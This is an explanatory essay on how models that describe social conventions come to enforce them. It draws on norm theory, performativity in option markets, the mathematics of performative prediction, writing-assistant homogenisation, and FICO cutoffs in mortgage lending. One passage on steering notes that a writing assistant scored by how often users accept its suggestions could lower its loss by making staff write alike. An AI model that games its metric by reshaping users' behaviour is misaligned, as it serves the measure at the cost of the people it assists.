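# How AI systems built to describe social conventions come to enforce them

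## Conventions, rules, and models that change what they describe

Many AI systems learn from records of what people have done, such as loan repayments, emails or moderators' decisions. A machine-learning program finds patterns in these records that help it predict the next case. The resulting model describes a practice, but organisations usually also use it to sort new cases, set targets, or fill in choices that nobody has made. People who depart from the pattern can then face new disadvantages. Philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists have each studied parts of this change from description to enforcement, using different vocabularies.

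Suppose a firm installs an email assistant that learns from two years of sent mail how colleagues write to each other. Nine in ten internal messages open with "Hi" and a first name. For some months the assistant only suggests that opening. Then the firm switches on a tone check, which flags any message that opens differently. Later, a dashboard shows each manager how many flags their team has received, although nobody at the firm decided that staff must write "Hi".

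### What kind of practice is a greeting?

A convention is a regular way of doing things that people follow because others do, and that could have been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account, which models conventions as equilibria of coordination games. In such a game, several arrangements would work, everyone wants to match everyone else, and once one arrangement is established, nobody gains by abandoning it alone. Putting the fork to the left of the plate is a convention, and so is using a particular sign language. The greeting "Hi Anna" is also a convention, as long as colleagues write it because everyone else does and readers don't wonder what it means. "Hello Anna" would have worked just as well if people had started with it.

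A social norm requires more than a convention does. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's 2006 account, people follow a social norm because they hold two beliefs. One is an empirical expectation, the belief that enough of the relevant people follow the practice in situations of this kind. The other is a normative expectation, the belief that enough of those people expect one to follow it, and perhaps that they will punish anyone who does not. The preference for conforming depends on these beliefs, so a person who greets everyone may have no reason to continue after losing them.

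Bicchieri's account also explains why people follow norms that go against their self-interest. Suppose a greeting takes a little effort, and two people writing to each other would each like to skip it but still receive one. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each writer does better by skipping the greeting, whether or not the other includes one, so both skip it and end up with curt mail that they like less than courteous mail. A norm changes how they rank the outcomes. Skipping while the other person greets falls from best to third best of the four outcomes, because the skipper believes that the other person expects a greeting and may resent its absence. Mutual greeting becomes stable, but mutual curtness stays stable too, so a norm can collapse when people stop believing that others follow it.

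Social psychologists also distinguish descriptive norms (what people commonly do) from injunctive norms (what people commonly approve of). The figure of nine messages in ten measures a descriptive norm. Counting greetings cannot show whether colleagues think less of somebody who leaves one out, which is a question about an injunctive norm. A rule is a stated or coded requirement with a consequence for breaking it. The firm has a rule if its handbook demands a greeting and managers reprimand those who omit it, or if the software refuses to send a message without one.

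So the same two words can be a convention among newcomers who copy what they see, a social norm among people who worry about seeming rude, and a rule once the software holds messages back. The sent mail would look much the same in all three cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several examples of how hard it is to infer the reasons for behaviour from the behaviour alone. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever they expected of others, so the habit is not a norm. Colin Turnbull, who studied the starving Ik people, reported in 1972 that hunters went out alone so that nobody could oblige them to share their prey. A program that learned only from data on those hunts would record solitary hunting and miss the sharing norm the hunters were trying to avoid. In another study from 1972, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried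 couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

An assistant that has only a firm's sent mail can learn the descriptive norm, which is what people usually write, but not what they disapprove of. If it flags a message as improper, the firm or its software supplier has added the disapproval. People make a similar inference on their own, from what is common to what is right, and psychologists have studied this in experiments.

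### Why unwritten norms resist full statement

If the firm tried to write down its greeting norm, it could never finish listing the exceptions. The fourth message in a quick exchange needs no greeting, and neither does a warning that the server is on fire. Two people who share a desk can skip it, though perhaps not on the day after a quarrel. Yet most of the staff would agree about each case as it came up.

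In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general feature of what they call implicit norms. Their standard example is how close to stand to somebody in conversation. People who share a culture recognise a breach, but they cannot give a consistent rule that separates breaches from acceptable cases, and when pressed for reasons they often make up poor ones. Part of the difficulty is that what is acceptable depends on context. A joke that is fine about one's own family may offend when told about a friend's, and conduct that suits a judge may not suit a litigant.

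Leibo and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing a person to a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. On this theory, an explicit norm is stored in memory as a sentence, which a person must recall before it can affect behaviour. Long repetition builds an implicit norm into the network that produces behaviour, much as training adjusts a language model's numerical weights, so there is no stored sentence to recall. This theory of the mind is open to dispute, but the observation that people agree on cases and fail to state the rule is better supported, because psychologists have documented it independently.

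Software is not necessarily cruder than a handbook, because a model that learns from examples does not need the norm in words either. If engineers regularly drop the greeting during an outage, and the mail records enough outages, the model can learn the exception without anybody stating it. It will tend to miss exceptions that are too rare in the mail to learn, and those that depend on facts outside the mail, such as the quarrel. However finely the model distinguishes between cases, the tone check still has to return a flag or no flag.

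Stating a norm does not by itself create a rule. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) counts both proverbs and laws as explicit norms in its glossary, although nobody is fined for ignoring a proverb. Putting a practice into words makes it easier to enforce, but somebody still has to enforce it.

### Performativity, from wedding vows to option prices

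The idea that a description or model can change what it describes has a long history and is usually called performativity. The word goes back to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* recounts a 1956 BBC radio talk in which Austin argued that some meaningful sentences are neither true nor false. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, is an act of marrying rather than a report of one, provided that both partners are free to marry and an authorised person conducts the ceremony. Austin called such sentences performative utterances.

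The French sociologist Michel Callon applied the term to economics in the 1990s. He argued that economics, broadly defined to include accountancy and marketing as well as academic theory, helps to build the markets it studies. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie then tried to make this claim precise enough to check. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), he distinguishes several grades of performativity and tests them on the options market.

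A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a set price on or before a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a method for pricing such options. It uses a portfolio of more basic assets that, with continual adjustment, pays exactly what the option pays. The option must cost the same as the portfolio, because otherwise somebody could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference at no risk, which is called arbitrage. The argument assumed that traders paid no commissions and could freely sell borrowed stock, which was far from true in the markets of the early 1970s. The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973.

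MacKenzie's weakest grade is generic performativity, which requires only that people in the market use the theory, as Chicago traders did. Effective performativity requires that using the theory make a difference to what happens. MacKenzie warns that use alone does not establish this, since people can apply a theory to a process that would have turned out the same without it. Some historians of economics have suggested that this happened with the celebrated use of game theory in American radio spectrum auctions.

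The third grade, called Barnesian performativity after the sociologist Barry Barnes, occurs when using a model makes the world more like the model. At first the formula fitted Chicago prices only roughly. The fit improved quickly during the 1970s, and by 1976–1978 it was good by the standards of social science. According to MacKenzie, traders used the model to find options that were cheap or expensive relative to one another. They bought the cheap ones and sold the expensive ones, which pushed prices towards the model's values. Trading conditions also slowly moved closer to the model's assumptions.

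After the crash of October 1987, prices moved away from the model in a lasting pattern. That would be strange if, as a sceptic might argue, the formula was simply correct and traders took a few years to discover it. Traders' use of the theory had made it truer for a while, though "not wholly or permanently", to adapt the judgement of MacKenzie (2003) in *An Equation and its Worlds*.

The crash may also be a case of the fourth grade, counterperformativity, in which using a model makes the world less like it. Before 1987 many investors had bought portfolio insurance, a technique for limiting losses that derived from option theory. If their selling deepened the crash, an application of the theory helped to end the conditions in which the theory fitted. MacKenzie concludes that nobody can determine how large a part portfolio insurance played. MacKenzie and Bamford stress that a model is counterperformative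 only if its use makes it less accurate, which excludes models that never fitted.

Accounts differ on how much the model changed, even at its height. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) credits economics with restoring the legitimacy that derivatives had lost in the first half of the twentieth century, but allows that performativity has limits. *Option Markets Implied Volatility* (Mixon, 2009) is more reserved. Trading surged once the exchange opened, but not every aspect of pricing changed with it, and Mixon concludes that the model refined methods of valuing and hedging that traders were already pursuing. If that is right, the model deserves less credit for how traders came to work, because they were already close to it. The same caution applies to any AI system that learns from an existing practice, because it starts out close to what people already do.

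Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, points out that people enact every social practice by taking part in it, so every practice is performative in a weak sense, and calling one performative adds little. Everyone who types "Hi Anna", for example, helps keep that convention alive. The interesting claim is that a model changed the convention, and supporting it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model.

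Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that the sociologists have blurred Austin's distinction between doing something by saying it and causing it to happen. Under the right conditions, saying "I promise" is making a promise, not causing one. A pricing formula, by contrast, affects prices causally, through people who learn it, trust it and trade on it. Mäki is right about option theory, but some AI systems do both. If a firm configures its system not to send messages with a low tone score, a low score amounts to a refusal in something close to Austin's sense, because the firm has given it that authority. When staff begin to write differently after a few refusals, the scores have also had a causal effect.

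### Prophecies, loops and targets

Performativity is related to three well-known ideas. The sociologist Robert K. Merton (father of the option theorist) described the first, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in 1948. His example is a bank run, in which depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, so they all withdraw their money and the bank fails. The prophecy depends on belief, but as MacKenzie notes, a model that engineers have built into software and routines can affect people who doubt it or have never heard of it. For example, an employee who thinks the tone check is silly still receives its flags.

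MacKenzie had another reason to avoid Merton's phrase, which implies that any false belief could make itself true. Suppose Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave double the correct price. Traders who relied on it would have lost money to those who did not, and the formula would soon have fallen out of use. Conventions have much weaker protection against such errors. If the email assistant had misread its data and suggested "Greetings, Anna" to everyone, nobody would have lost money, and after a year people at the firm might have been writing "Greetings". A wrong description of a convention is more likely to come true than a wrong price because the convention could have been different.

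The philosopher Ian Hacking uses the term "looping effects" for cases in which people react to being classified, their behaviour changes, and experts then have to revise the classification. His best-known example is multiple personality disorder. As the diagnosis spread, patients came to understand and present themselves through it, and clinicians changed their account of the disorder in response. Looping requires people to be aware, directly or through the institutions around them, of how others classify them. By contrast, a filter that discards unusual messages changes what circulates in a firm even if the senders never find out.

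Finally, Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. It comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. When governments set targets for the growth of the money supply because it had tracked spending and inflation, the old relationship weakened. The law is easy to confuse with counterperformativity because it concerns the link between a measure and what it stands for. Suppose the firm counts greetings because it cares about courtesy. Soon every message opens with "Hi", but the rest is as curt as ever. Barnesian performativity and Goodhart's law both apply here, because the description "staff here open with Hi" has become more accurate while the count has become useless as a sign of courtesy.

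### From a record to a cost

In *Algorithmic Performativity*, Moss gives an example of how a description turns into a requirement. Introductory machine learning courses often have students train a program to read handwritten digits from a collection called MNIST. Moss traces the images to forms that field staff of the US Census Bureau filled in (American high-school students wrote others). Census staff write numerals routinely for their work, and people elsewhere cross their sevens or put a flag on their ones. If a banking app uses such a program to read cheques, a customer whose sevens it cannot read has to rewrite them until they resemble those in the collection. The handwriting of a particular group of Americans thus becomes the standard that customers must meet to deposit their cheques.

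The example has four links, and so does the email case.

| Link | In the email case | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour is on record | The firm keeps two years of sent mail | Description |
| A model summarises it | The assistant estimates how usual each opening is | Description |
| The summary becomes a cutoff, target or default | The firm picks a score below which the tone check reacts | Decision about use |
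| Departures acquire a cost | Flags appear on messages and on the manager's dashboard | Enforcement |

The first two links are descriptive, but they still involve judgement. When the economist Mark Rubinstein tested option models on the Chicago exchange's records, he left out every trade from the first and last 1,000 seconds of the day because he considered prices at those times artificial. MacKenzie finds the exclusion perfectly sensible and adds that it reflected a view of what a natural market looks like. A firm makes a similar choice when it excludes messages sent at night or by contractors.

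The third link, setting a cutoff or a default, is the decisive one. A cutoff is the score at which a system's treatment of a person or item changes, and a default is what the system produces or assumes when nobody asks for anything else. The sent mail doesn't determine where the cutoff should lie, or whether there should be one. Somebody chooses it, if only by accepting the supplier's setting. Human decision-makers can still have discretion, or room to make exceptions, at this point. Nineteenth-century Chicago had written grades for wheat so that traders could buy "No. 2" without seeing it, but an inspector still had to look into the bin and decide whether the grain was clean enough for No. 1.

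Enforcement begins with the fourth link and means penalising departures from a practice, for example with refusal, removal, a warning or a lower score. Some theorists include the penalty in the definition of a norm. Leibo and colleagues call behaviour normative only when a conventional pattern of approval or disapproval supports it, and they count frowns and gossip as disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people often keep to norms when nobody could catch them breaking one. Separating norms from enforcement is more useful here, since a norm can go unenforced and software can enforce a pattern that nobody regards as a norm.

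The chain can also form a loop. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) describes a prosecutor's office that ranks its cases by a machine-learning score. The score affects which cases get attention and which witnesses are interviewed, and therefore the outcomes that the next version of the model will learn from. Computer scientists call the mathematical study of such loops performative prediction. De Unánue and Sobrino's claim that all deployed systems are at least effectively performative is too strong, because a deployed model has no effect if the prosecutors glance at the score and then take the cases in the order they would have chosen anyway.

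Hardening is the change from a flexible practice to a rule, and it has three signs. First, variation falls. The firm's mail once contained a dozen openings and now contains two. Second, exceptions become rarer. The manager who used to let a terse message from a tired engineer pass no longer does. Third, people who depart from the practice begin to face consequences. Any one of these signs can have another cause. Fashion can reduce variation without anyone being punished, and a strict new manager may stop making exceptions in an office that has no software.

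A model can also influence people without enforcing anything. In *The Power of Norms*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2024) argues that norms influence people most deeply by determining which options come to mind. An academic whose work is attacked does not weigh the drawbacks of punching the critic, because punching never occurs to them. An assistant that fills in "Hi Anna" before the writer has thought about an opening could work in the same way. It could considerably reduce the variety of greetings at the firm without any flags, dashboards or complaints. If the keystroke needed to delete the suggestion counted as enforcement, nearly all software would enforce something, and the term would have the same problem that Healy found with performativity.

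## Mathematical models of predictions that alter behaviour

A bank that retrains its risk model every year learns from loans it priced using last year's model. If the price of a loan affects whether the borrower can repay it, the bank's data partly reflect its own earlier predictions. Performative prediction, the theory of such situations, derives what follows if people react to a model in a given way. Simple models of the same kind also help with the harder problem of distinguishing a practice that narrows because people copy one another from one that narrows because people are worse off when they depart from it.

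### Forecasts that survive being published

Economists worried about predictions that alter behaviour long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change what people did and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, countered this argument. Suppose that the prediction and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and that a curve shows the outcome for each published prediction. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal line on which the outcome equals the prediction. So at least one forecast comes true even though everybody reacts to it, but the proof doesn't show how to find that forecast.

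Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning, which normally assumes that the data come from a fixed source. They write θ for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results once somebody deploys that model. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a single case z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

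PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the predictions and the cases. A good model can therefore be defined in two ways. A model is performatively stable if no alternative would do better on the data the deployed model produces, so retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no alternative would have a lower performative risk when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. An organisation can check stability with the data it has, but to check optimality it would need to know how people would have reacted to models it never deployed.

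### A loan book that settles at 10%

A hypothetical bank charges all its borrowers the same interest rate, and 6% of them default. It then trains a model to predict the default rate and adds a surcharge for predicted risk. The higher payments cause more borrowers to default, so the default rate becomes 6% plus 0.4 times the predicted rate. The bank retrains the model after every round of loans.

| Round | Predicted default rate | Default rate that follows |
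|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 9.36% |
| 3 | 9.36% | 9.74% |
| 4 | 9.74% | 9.90% |
| Eventually | 10% | 10% |

The process stops at 10% because 6 plus 0.4 times 10 is 10. The model is then perfectly calibrated, meaning that the default rate among borrowers matches the rate it predicts. But the surcharge causes four of those ten percentage points. Another bank, whose borrowers default at 10% whatever it charges them, would have the same figures in its books, and an auditor who compared predictions with defaults would pass both models.

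To tell the two banks apart, the auditor would need predictions that varied for reasons unrelated to the borrowers. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner et al., 2022) treats a deployed prediction as an intervention on the outcome and estimates its effect by including past predictions among the inputs. This can work if the organisation kept those predictions and had added some randomness to them. If every prediction was a smooth, fixed function of the borrower's features, the method is no longer guaranteed to recover the effect.

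The stable model is also not the optimal one here. With squared error as the loss, predicting 10% gives an average loss of 0.09 per borrower. Predicting 0% removes the surcharge, so only 6% default and the average loss falls to 0.06. The loss is lower even though the prediction is off by six points, because a group in which fewer people default is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss by changing the outcome steering, as opposed to learning. An email assistant whose supplier scores it by how often users accept its suggestions could also benefit from steering, because it will do best among staff who all write the same thing.

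Predictions can also prevent the outcomes they forecast. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2026) contrast two kinds of hospital model. A high predicted risk of readmission can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, so the useful prediction looks wrong. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies and the harmful prediction looks accurate. Kim and Perdomo (2022) refer to such cases in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* when they write that "accuracy can be a paradoxical notion". Retraining can make matters worse, because a new readmission model trained on patients the old one helped may learn that frail patients are at low risk. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls this kind of distortion performative bias.

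### When retraining settles down, and when it does not

The loan book settled because borrowers reacted only moderately. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining converges to a single stable model whenever ε < γ/β, where the three symbols have the following meanings:

- ε (sensitivity) is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The shift is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting how much moves and how far.
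- β (smoothness) limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change a little. A large β means that a small shift in the data can pull the best-fitting model a long way.
- γ (strong convexity) is the minimum curvature of the loss around its lowest point. A large γ means that the data pin the best model down firmly.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the lending example, squared error makes β and γ equal and ε is 0.4, so the distance from 10% shrinks from 4 points to 1.6, then 0.64, then 0.26. If each point of predicted default instead raised the actual default rate by 1.2 points, predictions would climb from 6% to 13.2%, 21.8% and 32.2%, and keep rising until everybody defaulted. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions is dropped.

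A stable model may still exist beyond the threshold, but it can be very hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that just above the threshold the task can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists expect no efficient method. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model. The hard cases involve models with many parameters, unlike the loan book, which has only one. An organisation could then keep retraining indefinitely, with each model out of date as soon as it is deployed.

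Cutoffs can prevent retraining from reaching a stable model. Suppose that a school tutors all its pupils if the predicted dropout rate is at least one half, that tutoring always works, and that without it all of them drop out. A prediction of 1 leads to no dropouts, so the retrained model predicts 0. The school then cancels the tutoring, all the pupils drop out, and the next model predicts 1 again. Perdomo and colleagues give the mathematical form of this example, in which no stable model exists and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The convergence theorem does not cover such abrupt reactions. A cutoff can also prevent the collection of data that would show it was wrong. Fybish and Susnjak note that a lender that refuses applicants below a certain score has repayment data only on the people it approved.

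*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that smooth reactions are not necessary, at least when predictions affect outcomes but not people's features. It proves that an efficient procedure can find calibrated predictions however people respond, if it may randomise. It also shows that calibrated predictions can be uninformative. Suppose an event's probability is always one percentage point away from the published forecast, on the side nearer to 50%. A forecaster who alternates between 50% and very slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but the event is a coin toss and the forecasts explain nothing about it. If the forecaster published 0% instead, the event would happen only one time in a hundred, but the forecaster could not learn this from the data collected under the first policy.

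### Two ways to narrow a convention

In lending, a prediction can be right or wrong about an outcome such as repayment, but a convention consists only of what people do. Suppose that a firm's email assistant rates the formality of messages from 0 to 100, and that the staff's usual scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points. The assistant always suggests the current average. If everybody moves a fifth of the way towards the suggestion in each round, the standard deviation also shrinks by a fifth each round, from 10 points to 8 after the first and 3.3 after the fifth.

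Left to run, this process would eventually remove all variety. Real offices have new arrivals, changes of mood and outside influences, so suppose that each round also adds fresh individual variation with a standard deviation of 3. The spread is then 5.7 after five rounds and settles at 5, where the assistant removes as much variety each round as the staff add. The staff have become more alike, though not identical, without any penalty for being different.

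In another version of the example, the original staff, with their spread of 10, use a tone check instead of the assistant. Each writer feels discomfort equal to the square of their distance from their preferred style, and the check adds a penalty equal to twice the square of their distance from the office average. To minimise the total, each writer moves to a third of their preferred distance from the average, so the spread drops to 3.3 at once.

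Five rounds of pure drift and one penalty therefore produce the same spread, but the effects of withdrawing the software differ. Without the assistant, people keep the habits they have drifted into, and variety returns only as fast as new variation builds up, whereas removing the tone check lets everybody go back to their preferred style and the spread returns to 10. The tone check also keeps people from writing as they prefer. Somebody who would like to write 15 points from the average writes 5 points from it and is still penalised, while somebody who has drifted is writing in the style they now prefer. The contrast would be weaker in a real office, where people may come to prefer a style that they first adopted under pressure. But falling variation, the first sign of hardening, is not enough on its own to identify which process is at work.

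### Shared and personalised writing assistants

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study a richer version of the drift model. They represent an author's style as a set of frequencies for features such as words and sentence constructions. Each author has a fixed preferred style. In every round, the author's current style moves part of the way towards a mix of this preferred style and the assistant's style. The weight on the assistant's style, λ, runs from 0 for an author who ignores the assistant's style to 1 for one who adopts it completely.

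They compare three arrangements. When all authors have the same λ below 1, the results are as follows:

| Assistant | Where styles end up | Gap left between two authors if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared and fixed | Around the assistant's original style | Half the gap between their preferred styles |
| Shared and updated on authors' text | Around a weighted average of the authors' preferred styles | Half |
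| Personalised and updated | Around that kind of average, but further apart | Three-quarters if two-thirds of the feedback is the author's own; all of it if the feedback is entirely the author's own |

The second row shows that, in this model, feedback moves the shared norm but does not by itself bring authors any closer together. This is surprising, given the common worry that assistants trained on AI-assisted text will make language ever more uniform. The result depends on every author having the same λ. In the simulations, which gave 100 authors differing values, the updated shared assistant ended with less diversity than the fixed one. Personalisation had a larger effect. The diversity score rose from about 0.057 when all feedback came from the population to 0.171 when each assistant learned only from its own author.

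Thejaswi and colleagues then let authors choose λ. Conforming makes a text easier to read and may please reviewers, but authors lose some of their own style and become harder to tell apart. Suppose that legibility is worth 3 units, and that keeping one's own style and standing out are worth 1 each. Self-interested authors set λ to two-thirds, but one-half would be best for the group and would make diversity (measured by squared distance) 2.25 times as high. Authors conform too much because each ignores how their own distinctiveness helps others stand out. If nobody values standing out, the self-interested choice is also best for the group, and convergence is simply useful standardisation.

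These results assume squared costs, unrelated personal quirks and, in the part about choice, a fixed assistant and a level of conformity that authors set once. The model also leaves out editors, colleagues and everything else people read, and Thejaswi and colleagues did not estimate its parameters from real writing. The main difficulty for the question of enforcement is that they interpret λ as pressure from institutions or rewards, but an author who copied the assistant out of habit would have the same λ as one who feared a bad review.

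### Lock-in without a penalty

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, ask whether feedback between people and language models could entrench false beliefs. In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI system each take noisy measurements to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI also pools the users' beliefs and reports the result back to them. The users treat this report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

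The outcome depends on the number of users multiplied by the weight the AI gives each user's belief and the weight each user gives the AI's report. If the product is 1 or less, everybody eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the probability that the group fails to reach the truth is 1, and in the simulations the group became confident of a false value. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 if both weights exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so larger groups may not pass the threshold as easily as this suggests. The result also depends on double counting, which users could reduce by treating the AI's report as partly a reflection of their own views.

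Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 agents, all played by a small language model, that repeatedly consulted an "authority" on four contested topics from Reddit. Opinions bunched near one extreme or the other on every topic. This is weak evidence about people, because the agents were told to consult the authority and how much to trust it.

Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could test. When they followed heavy users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. They say they do not know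 why the drops occurred.

Even if the loop is real, the theorem does not carry over directly to conventions. It concerns beliefs that new measurements can correct, whereas conventions such as greetings are neither accurate nor inaccurate. This kind of lock-in also involves no penalty. People keep the belief because they are confident of it, so a practice could become very hard to change in this way without anyone enforcing it.

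### What the equations leave out

D(θ) records how behaviour changes but not why. It could be the same whether borrowers default because their payments rose or because the more reliable ones went to another bank. It does not represent people's beliefs about what others expect, so it cannot distinguish a convention from a social norm. It also has no entry for the case where no model is deployed. The 6% baseline in the lending example is an assumption, and an analyst studying a real bank would have to find the actual figure.

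The basic theory also leaves out time. In it, deploying the same model twice always produces the same distribution, whatever happened in between. Conventions depend on their history, so if staff have spent a year writing "Greetings", bringing back the old assistant may not bring back "Hi". Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe extensions in which the next distribution depends on the current one. They also note that the basic theory does not specify how long people take to react, which might be hours for drivers and years for borrowers. The theory also allows people to respond to a model's exact parameters, although most loan applicants see only a decision.

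A deeper limit is that the theory fixes the possible features and outcomes in advance. It can represent people moving from "repaid" to "defaulted", or opening a credit card to improve their score. It has no natural way to represent Hacking's looping effects, in which the categories themselves change. An analyst could add new categories, but only after thinking of them.

The main limitation of the theorems is that they show what can happen but not how often it does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss a measure of how far a firm can move people's behaviour, called performative power, but someone still has to estimate it in each case. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit data but used their own formula for how applicants would react. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected D(θ) by deploying a series of models in the real world. The 0.4 in the lending example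 is also invented. If the true figure were 0.004, the default rate would settle at 6.02%, and the loop would exist but have no practical importance.

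## Lending records: how a credit score became a cutoff

Records from the US mortgage market show how a score that described borrowers came to have a cutoff, who set it, and what happened to people who scored one point below it. These records include letters to lenders, contracts, software notes and data on millions of loans, and they provide evidence that mathematical models cannot.

### What a FICO score predicts

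A FICO score is a number, normally between 300 and 850, that ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. A higher score means a lower risk. The score is named after Fair, Isaac and Company, which designed it. America's three large credit bureaus calculate it from their records of people's cards, loans and repayments. According to *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007), the score reflects the probability of a "negative credit event" within two years, which could be anything from one missed payment to bankruptcy.

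The score leaves out a lot that matters to a mortgage lender. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) explains that it excludes income and occupation because the bureaus would find such data too expensive to collect and keep up to date. The score's two-year horizon is also short for a loan that may run for thirty years. Researchers at Freddie Mac, a large buyer of mortgages, found in 1993 that the score's predictive power fell by about a quarter when they looked three to five years ahead. Risk also changes gradually along the scale, so the repayment records show no sharp difference between people at 619 and people at 620.

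### A letter to lenders in 1995

The US government created Freddie Mac and its older rival, Fannie Mae, to keep money available for home loans. The two companies buy mortgages from lenders rather than lending to home buyers themselves, and they either keep the mortgages or bundle them into securities for investors. Because many lenders want to sell to them, their conditions for buying a loan affect how lenders treat applicants.

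Until the mid-1990s those conditions filled thick rulebooks. Poon, who traced the spread of the score through trade journals, official documents and interviews, reports that lenders interpreted the rules so differently that one lender's A-minus loan looked like another's B. Brokers, who earned commission, could also "cleanse" the credit reports they compiled. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac responded by adding more rules. A former Fair Isaac specialist told Poon that eventually nobody could have made a loan while following them to the letter.

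Freddie Mac was by then building software to assess loans statistically, and it needed credit data that brokers could not alter. It could have fed the bureaus' raw data into its own formula. Instead it used the ready-made FICO score, and on 11 July 1995 it sent lenders a letter about how to read it. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, set out the letter's three tiers:

| FICO score | What Freddie Mac asked of the lender |
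|---|---|
| Above 660 | A basic review to confirm that the borrower is willing to repay |
| 620 to 660 | A comprehensive review of the borrower's whole credit history |
| Below 620 | A particularly detailed review, treating the score as a strong sign of unwillingness to repay unless there are extenuating circumstances |

The score was a guide to how closely lenders should review an application, not whether they should approve it. Poon describes 660 as a soft minimum, because other strengths in the application could make up for a lower score. Freddie Mac had evidence for its tiers. In its own data, borrowers below 620 were 18 times as likely to enter foreclosure as borrowers above 660.

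Fannie Mae adopted the same mark that October. Industry insiders told Poon that Fannie Mae had no choice, because it was receiving loans that Freddie Mac had rejected. Both companies built the scores into the underwriting software they supplied to lenders, Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. Standard & Poor's, which rates securities, used FICO scores when it tested other firms' software, so those firms had a reason to include them too. The share of mortgages with a credit score in their underwriting data rose from half of prime loans and 30% of others in 1998 to virtually all of both by 2003.

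In the process, 660 became detached from the rest of the assessment. A "prime" lender came to mean one whose customers scored 660 or more, and a "subprime" lender one whose customers scored lower. Federal Reserve manuals for bank examiners reported 660 as the industry's benchmark but did not endorse any single cutoff. By this point 660 was a convention in Lewis's sense. A nearby number would have worked as well, but a lender would have gained little by using one while investors, rating agencies and competitors all sorted loans at 660.

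### How 620 became a floor

The lower mark, 620, eventually became a condition of sale. Bubb and Kaufman, who consulted Freddie Mac executives, report that the underwriting programs calculated default risk as a smooth function of the score. The designers then added "overwrites" for certain groups, such as borrowers below 620. An applicant at 619 was therefore more likely than a nearly identical applicant at 620 to receive a "refer" instead of an "approve". After a "refer", the lender could review the application manually, which might mean asking for more documents or interviewing the applicant.

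Neither company refused loans below 620 at this stage. Fannie Mae wrote in 1997 that it specified no minimum score. Freddie Mac had repeatedly told lenders not to view 620 as an absolute threshold, according to a 1998 article that Bubb and Kaufman quote. The repetition suggests that lenders were ignoring the advice. Part of the industry already believed in a minimum score, about a decade before one existed. Keys and colleagues cite an analyst at the Congressional Budget Office who wrote that, in the market of the 1990s, 620 was seen as the lowest score at which either company would buy a loan. They also quote a lender's website that promised a second review of every application below 620, with "no exceptions".

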